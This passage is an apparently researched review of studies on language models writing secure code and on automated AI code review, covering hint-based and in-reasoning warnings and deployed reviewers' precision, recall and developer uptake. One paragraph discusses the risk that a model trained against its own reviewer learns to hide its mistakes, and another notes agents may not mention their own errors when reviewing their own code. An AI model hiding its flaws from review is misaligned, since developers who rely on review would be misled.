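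These false-alarm rates are far above the 3.7% that Farrag measured when current models judged whether short functions were correct. One likely reason is that correctness can mostly be judged from the task description, whereas security also depends on who can reach the function and with what input. A cautious reviewer can raise a concern about almost any program that handles files or passwords. Some of these concerns may also be justified, since a program labelled secure can have a flaw that the label doesn't cover.

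The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 83.8% accurate on 142 newly generated programs that people had labelled. It is unlikely to know more about security than GPT-5.5, so its success also suggests that the labels follow conventions a judge can learn.

CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages, offers better material for such tests. It includes two solutions to each task, one that works but is insecure and one that works and is secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used CWEval's tests to measure how securely models write code, but researchers could also use the paired solutions to measure how well models review it.

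### Warning the model before it writes

If models can recognize a flaw but still write it into their code, a reminder should help. The simplest reminder is an instruction to write secure code, but its effect varies widely. In *Broken by Default*, it reduced the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8% and left flaws in memory allocation almost unchanged. When Xu and colleagues gave a similar instruction to six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure programs rose from 21.8% to 84.3%.

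The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Some CyberNative tasks ask for a dangerous function, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. A model that follows such a request writes insecure code, but it can identify `strcpy` as dangerous and easily replace it once told that security matters. The missing limit in `read_ints` is harder to notice because nothing in the code looks dangerous. Xu and colleagues also turned off optional reasoning, which may have lowered the first figure.

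A more specific reminder names the likely flaws. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had eight models list five weaknesses that might arise in each task, then write the program using the list. For a web function that deletes an image named by the user, one hint was that an attacker could manipulate the path to delete other files. The hints reduced the share of programs with the expected flaw by 1.9 percentage points on average and by 12.4 points for GPT-4o. Some small models did slightly worse with their own hints. Hints that named the right weakness and explained how it could arise in the task worked much better than vague ones.

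Xu and colleagues divided the work differently in a system called BRACE:

1. A model reads the task and names the weaknesses most likely to arise, using identifiers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software flaws.
2. A fixed program discards any identifier that is not on the list and looks up the official description and recommended defences for the rest.
3. The model that will write the code receives the task and this advice.

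With four small open models as writers, the results on CyberNative were:

| What the writer received | Secure programs |
|---|---|
| An instruction to write secure code | 33.9% |
| Advice about randomly chosen weaknesses | 44.2% |
| Its own insecure draft and its own review of it | 54.9% |
| Only the names of the likely weaknesses | 88.0% |
| The names and the official advice | 91.2% |

The fourth row is the best evidence that the models had already learned the defences, because giving them a few names helped almost as much as giving them the full advice. The third row is a more direct test of the discriminator-generator gap. Each model wrote a draft, reviewed it and repaired it from its own notes, which raised the share of secure programs from 17.8% in the drafts to 54.9%.

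Some of BRACE's lead over self-review must come from having a better reviewer, so the lead doesn't show that warnings work better before code is written than after. The models writing the code had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. In self-review, each had to find the flaws in its own code, while in BRACE, a 31-billion-parameter model named the risks for all of them. On CWEval, this larger model included the labelled weakness among its first three guesses for 58% of the tasks, compared with 9–33% for the smaller models. The scores also depend on the small judge from the previous experiment, which was trained on the same dataset.

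The gains are smaller when measured by tests that run the code. On CWEval, where the models had ten attempts at each task, they produced at least one working and secure program for 49.7% of tasks without any security instruction, 61.9% with a general one, and 69.6% with BRACE. On a benchmark of complete web applications, BRACE raised the share of Gemma 4's applications that were both working and secure from 33.8% to 42.2%, but lowered the share that worked at all from 65.9% to 62.0%.

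### Repairing code after a scan

Because models raise so many false alarms, some researchers use fixed rules to detect flaws and the model only to repair them. Gong and colleagues scanned programs with two rule-based tools, CodeQL and Bandit, sent each warning back to the model, and repeated this up to five times. GPT-4 repaired 85.5% of its own flawed programs and 77.4% of GPT-3.5's. With one attempt and no scanner, but given the type of weakness, it repaired 55% of its own and 61% of GPT-3.5's. Gong and colleagues suggest that models have a "blind spot" for their own flaws, but the single-attempt difference is only six programs, and it reversed when scanners were used. The two experiments used different tasks, though, since the one with scanners included only tasks that CodeQL could check.

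Yan and colleagues also used CodeQL to find the flaws and models to repair them. The share of GPT-4o's programs with the expected flaw fell by 7.3, 15.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. CodeQL both guided the repairs and measured the result, so a model could also have succeeded by rewriting the code into a form that CodeQL doesn't recognise. Flaws that CodeQL's rules don't cover would not have triggered a repair or counted against the result.

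### Warning the model while it drafts

Reasoning models usually draft a program well before they deliver it. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, studied six recent open models and found that between 52% and nearly 100% of the delivered lines had already appeared word for word in a draft. Their system uses the time between draft and delivery:

1. A parser watches the model's reasoning and recognises each line of code as soon as it is complete.
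2. Fixed rules check the line. Rules that need more context, such as those that trace user input into a database query, wait until the function or code block is finished.
3. If a rule matches, the system interrupts the model and inserts a warning that quotes the code, names the flaw and suggests a fix.
4. The model continues from there and decides what to change.

The model repairs the flaws that the rules detect. Han and colleagues tested this on tasks where two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, had written insecure code at least once in five attempts. The share of runs that ended in working and secure code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%, depending on the model and benchmark. Giving the same warnings after the model delivered its code produced results within six percentage points of these, but used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens.

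These results depend on rules that a language model wrote after seeing insecure programs that Qwen and Gemma produced for the same tasks. The rules caught 99.7% of the insecure programs in the study. When Han and colleagues wrote rules from a random half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the rules caught only 7.0%. With the standard rules of Semgrep, a public scanner, only 27.7% of Qwen's results and 23.2% of Gemma's were both working and secure. The experiment therefore shows how well models repair flaws when something else detects almost all of them, which no available rule set does on new tasks.

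Han and colleagues also tried prompting the models without rules. They told each model that its code would run under strict security requirements and asked it to reread its draft and fix any weaknesses. On average, this produced working and secure code in about 62% of Qwen's runs and 59% of Gemma's, more than twice the success rate with the standard rules. On these tasks, the models' own knowledge helped more than an off-the-shelf scanner.

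In 72% of 187 runs that still ended in insecure code despite the prompt, the model had named the potential flaw. Sometimes it left out the defence on the grounds that nobody had asked for it or that another part of the system would provide it. In other cases it built an incomplete defence. This also happened in a run without the prompt, where Qwen had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Its reasoning noted that "#" and "?" would make a prefix invalid, but the check it wrote looked only for slashes and empty text. The prefix "evil.com#" passes that check and sends the request to evil.com. This is more direct evidence of unused knowledge than the comparison in *Broken by Default*, because the model named the danger and failed to act on it within one piece of reasoning.

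The models also fix some flaws without being warned about them. SecReason's rules matched drafts in 70 runs that ended in secure code. Of those drafts, 45 were actually vulnerable until the model fixed them later in its reasoning.

Han and colleagues then deliberately made the rules raise false alarms in tasks where the models had always written secure code. The share of programs that stopped working rose by at most 4.0 percentage points when the warnings came during drafting, and by up to 10.7 when they came after delivery. In the runs they examined, the model rejected 45% of the false warnings outright during drafting and checked another 38% against its plan before acting. After delivery, it accepted 75% of them. A model that is still reasoning about its code can filter a scanner's false alarms, but asking it to fix finished code seems to encourage it to change something.

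### Whether newer models write safer code

Finding security flaws would matter less if models wrote secure code in the first place. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases of each family. Each model wrote 100 programs for every CWEval task, for a total of 380,800 programs. The researchers tested each program with ordinary inputs and with an attack. They measured the "functionality-security gap", the difference between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. Unlike the discriminator-generator gap, it doesn't involve how well a model judges code.

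In every model family, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest, but none closed the gap between working code and code that is also secure. Newer models also write more working code, so the gap can stay wide even as security improves. With one attempt per task, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was not significantly smaller than its predecessors'. Smaller models in a family were usually less secure than the flagship, but this difference shrank over time.

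Progress on individual flaws was uneven. Most models still failed to prevent log injection, in which an attacker forges an entry in the program's log, for instance by including a line break in a username. The newest commercial models also made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. An average security score would hide these setbacks, so developers can't assume that an upgrade makes every kind of program safer. The study's newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, are from the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

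### Unknown flaws in mature software

Livshits noted in February 2026 that tools based on language models were increasingly finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in existing software. Some of this software had already been closely examined by expert testers or heavily fuzzed, meaning that a machine had fed it huge numbers of unusual inputs. He expects the same model-based methods to work on generated code.

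This is good evidence that models can find flaws beyond familiar textbook patterns. They may do even better with newly generated code, which nobody has fuzzed and which probably contains more obvious mistakes. But lists of discoveries don't show how many flaws the model missed in the same software, or how much computation it used for each one it found. A company that reviews hundreds of changes a day may not be able to search each one as thoroughly.

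The results are compatible with the high false-alarm rates on CyberNative because the tasks differ. A model searching for unknown flaws can make many wrong guesses if it tests them and reports only attacks that work, while the judges on CyberNative had to decide from the text alone. Requiring a working attack before a complaint would remove most false alarms from code review too, but the reviewer would need a copy of the system to attack. For `read_ints`, the reviewer would have to find out whether the program runs with 32-bit sizes and whether any outsider can choose n, neither of which is visible in the function.

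A search that finds no flaws doesn't prove that the code is secure. According to Livshits, defenders also face constraints that attackers don't, such as having to avoid damaging the systems they test. And because code stays in use while models improve, next year's best model may find flaws that today's best model missed in a thorough search.

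## Automatic code review in use

Companies now use AI models to review thousands of proposed code changes a day. Nobody has labelled this code as right or wrong beforehand, and a reviewer is useful only if developers keep reading its comments. OpenAI described its reviewer in December 2025, and independent researchers have since studied similar reviewers on public code. Their results are less favourable than the companies' reports, although the best reviewers find many bugs that people missed.

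### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or often wrong, however many bugs it could find. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. By their reckoning, a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

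Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, reading the comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes a further 15. If the comment is correct with probability p, it pays when

60p − 5 − 15(1 − p) > 0,

which simplifies to 75p > 20, or p above about 27%. Other costs give very different thresholds:

| Comment | Minutes saved if right | Minutes to check | Extra minutes lost if wrong | Pays if right more than |
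|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 15 | 27% of the time |
| Bug that would cause an outage | 600 | 5 | 15 | 3% |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to confirm | 60 | 30 | 15 | 60% |
| Point of style | 4 | 5 | 15 | never |

A good reviewer should therefore report a suspected outage even when the suspicion is faint, but not mention a typo even when it is certain. People can easily underestimate how long it takes to check a comment. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled deciding that a comment was wrong, then spending an hour finding out that it was right. If every check took an hour, a comment that saves an hour of work would have no net benefit.

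The threshold is also harder to meet when bugs are rare. If 10 programs in 1,000 are wrong, only about 21% of the warnings from Farrag's models would be justified, so with the figures in the first row, the warnings would waste more time than they save.

### What OpenAI's reviewer can see

Most earlier automatic reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but it leaves out how the change affects the rest of the program. OpenAI had experienced engineers judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved its performance further.

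Trębacz and colleagues keep this reviewer separate from the checks they use to train code generators. A training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms are acceptable because no person has to read them. It can also use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer intended, often from an incomplete specification, without losing the developer's trust. If one checker did both jobs, a generator trained to pass its checks might learn to write overcautious or stylised code.

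The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, trained on different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues therefore watch for signs that the model is learning to write code that gets past its own review. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in human-written code. The comparison is hard to interpret because the reviewer would comment on less of Codex's code whether Codex had learned to hide its mistakes or its code had improved.

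### How much computation a review needs

Trębacz and colleagues tested whether checking code takes less computation than writing it. They collected comments that an earlier model reviewer had made and people had confirmed, then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with different limits on its reasoning. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, the model found a large share of the known serious bugs. Raising the limit mostly reduced false alarms.

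Recall was consistently lower on Codex's code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. Codex's mistakes may take more work to find, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong generators make errors that are harder to catch.

The study counts only bugs that were already known, so, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct. It probably also overstates recall, because a model had already found every bug in the test. Suppose the code contains 100 bugs and the earlier reviewer found 50. If the new reviewer finds 45 of those and 10 of the other 50, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 55%.

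Extra computation made more difference in a test that used bugs found by people. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) raised the effort setting of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from lowest to highest. Its recall rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

### What an edit or a silence means

In everyday use, OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The lower rate for Codex's code could mean that comments on it are less accurate, or that people are less careful with code they did not write.

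An edit does not prove that the code had a bug. Authors may make a harmless change because it is quicker than arguing, especially when Codex makes the edit for them. Han and colleagues found that models also tend to change finished code when given false warnings about it. The lack of an edit does not prove a false alarm either, since the author may have dismissed a correct comment or postponed the repair.

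A lack of comments from the reviewer is even weaker evidence that code is sound. Suppose 200 of 1,000 Codex changes contain a bug, and the reviewer comments on 360 changes. If it catches 60% of the bugs, 80 remain among the 640 changes without comments. If it catches 30%, 140 remain. The comment rate is 36% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but it gives no figures or comparison group.

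### Other companies' reviewers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that also favours precision. Up to seven specialised agents check a change for problems in areas such as security and performance. A coordinator then removes duplicates, drops doubtful findings and posts a single comment. The security agent has instructions to ignore "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions". An agent that followed them might well not report the bug in `read_ints`, which fails only on a 32-bit system when someone asks for over a billion integers.

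In 30 days, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes, most of them more than once. Each review produced an average of 1.2 findings and cost an average of $1.19, and the median review took under four minutes. Serious findings block a change unless an engineer overrides the system, and engineers did this for 0.6% of changes. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the rules favour approval and most changes need no override. The share of blocked changes that engineers overrode would be better evidence. Cloudflare does not measure how many findings were correct, and it warns that the system has trouble with subtle timing bugs and with effects on other systems.

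Wang and Smith report in *The Verification Stack* that the average time to merge a change fell by 58% after their company, OpenHands, introduced a review bot on one of its projects. They had no control group, and coding tools were improving over the same months. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 changes in which automated review coincided with longer times to close a change.

Wang and Smith also report that the bot's precision is approaching that of human reviewers. They count a suggestion as correct if a model finds it reflected in the merged code, and they count a review with no suggestions as 100% precise. If the bot made no suggestions on half of the changes, and developers adopted 40% of its suggestions on the rest, its average precision by this method would be 70%.

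An earlier OpenHands result shows a risk of relying on benchmarks. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a small model that scores an agent's work before anyone reviews it. When trained only on benchmark tasks, the model had an AUC of 45–48% on real work, slightly worse than guessing. Training it on whether code from real sessions survived in the project raised the AUC to 69%. Code can survive without being correct, but the model trained only on benchmarks did not predict survival either.

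### How developers respond in open projects

Independent studies of public projects give very different figures for how often developers accept agents' comments, mainly because they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) counted discussions that somebody had marked as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) checked whether the merged code had changed. The table compares their results with OpenAI's.

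| Where | What counts as acceptance | Agents' comments | People's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 open Python projects | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | 55–73%, depending on the agent | – |
| OpenAI | The author edits the code | 53% | – |
| 300 open projects, human-written code | A related change follows directly and stays in the merged code | 25% | 48% |
| The same 300 projects, only comments that propose replacement code | The merged code moves closer to the proposal | 17% | 57% |

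*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem. Anyone with the right permissions can close a discussion without changing the code, so the first row probably overstates how useful the comments were.

The last row probably understates how often agents' suggestions identify real problems. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 agent suggestions that developers had not adopted. Of these, 29% were incorrect, but in 24% of cases the developer had fixed the problem in another way. Another 16% were unnecessary or raised problems the code already dealt with.

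Most comments get no reply to show what the developer thought of them. About 85–87% of the conversations that agents started ended without a reply. Cynthia and colleagues found replies to 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments, or 7%. Developers may have thought the other comments were wrong, or may never have read them.

Zhong and colleagues' comparison is better evidence than OpenHands' claim of near-human precision, because it covers hundreds of projects and uses the same measure for agents and people. Developers accepted human suggestions more than three times as often as agents' suggestions. However, the data end in November 2025, and review agents have improved since.

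Zhong and colleagues also found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code. About 31% of these conversations led directly to a related change, compared with 25% when agents reviewed human-written code. OpenAI's figures show the opposite pattern, so the two sources don't consistently show that agents' comments on their own code are less useful. Neither source shows how many of their own mistakes the agents failed to mention.

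In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45% of changes reviewed only by automated tools and 68% of those reviewed only by people. They attribute the lower rate to noisy comments from the tools, but they measured noise only in rejected changes, so they can't show that those changes had noisier comments than merged ones. The rate may also be lower because maintainers didn't bother to review changes they did not want.

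### Bugs that get past people and tests

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, measured recall more directly. They collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged. The other half were merged, and the researchers traced them back from later fixes. The review agents saw the project as it stood at the time and were not told that there was a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its five top-ranked comments identified the bug.

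| Reviewer | Found, of bugs that people caught | Found, of bugs that escaped | Average comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 2.1–2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 2.7–3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 5.8–6.8 |

Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, at a cost of about $3 per review. This is the best evidence that a model can add to human review.

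The benchmark does not measure precision. Opus 5 made nearly seven comments on each change with an escaped bug, and only about one in ten of those comments is certain to have identified the known bug. The others may have identified real problems or been false alarms. If they were all false alarms, Opus 5's precision would be well below the 27% threshold.

Recall was up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from two large company repositories than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The models may also have seen some of the public fixes in training, which would have inflated the open-source results.

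The agents opened the file containing the bug in 96% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56%. They could run code but did so in just 8% of their steps. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated what it was supposed to do. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake with Gu and colleagues' counterfeits in 2024.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied bugs that tests had missed, using 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The AI reviewers could read the project and run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong patches that each model accepted.

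| Effort setting | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67% | 65% | 78% |
| Medium | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| High | 45% | 49% | 51% |

These rates are far above the 1.0% that Farrag measured on short functions. However, Shen and colleagues' patches are closer to what a reviewer would face in a project that already runs tests. Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at every setting. If one incoming patch in six were wrong, accepting only those that Opus 5.5 approved at medium effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

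The true rates of false acceptance may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. The other 23 patches are too few to establish that higher effort helps.

### Over-reliance

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82% of the bugs in their benchmark, assuming that people still catch every bug they caught without the agent. Trębacz said that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer for verification and warned that they might take its approval to mean that code was safe to deploy. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received model-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

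*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written changes in popular repositories had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

People also seem to become less critical of agents' code with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written changes. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable.

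If people were approving bad code too readily, developers should have to fix it more often afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for such an increase at one company. Within a week of an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature. They were more active in general, with no significant excess of fixes beyond that. The data did not show whether a fix repaired the earlier change or something else, and they excluded bugs that nobody noticed within two weeks, which would include many security flaws.
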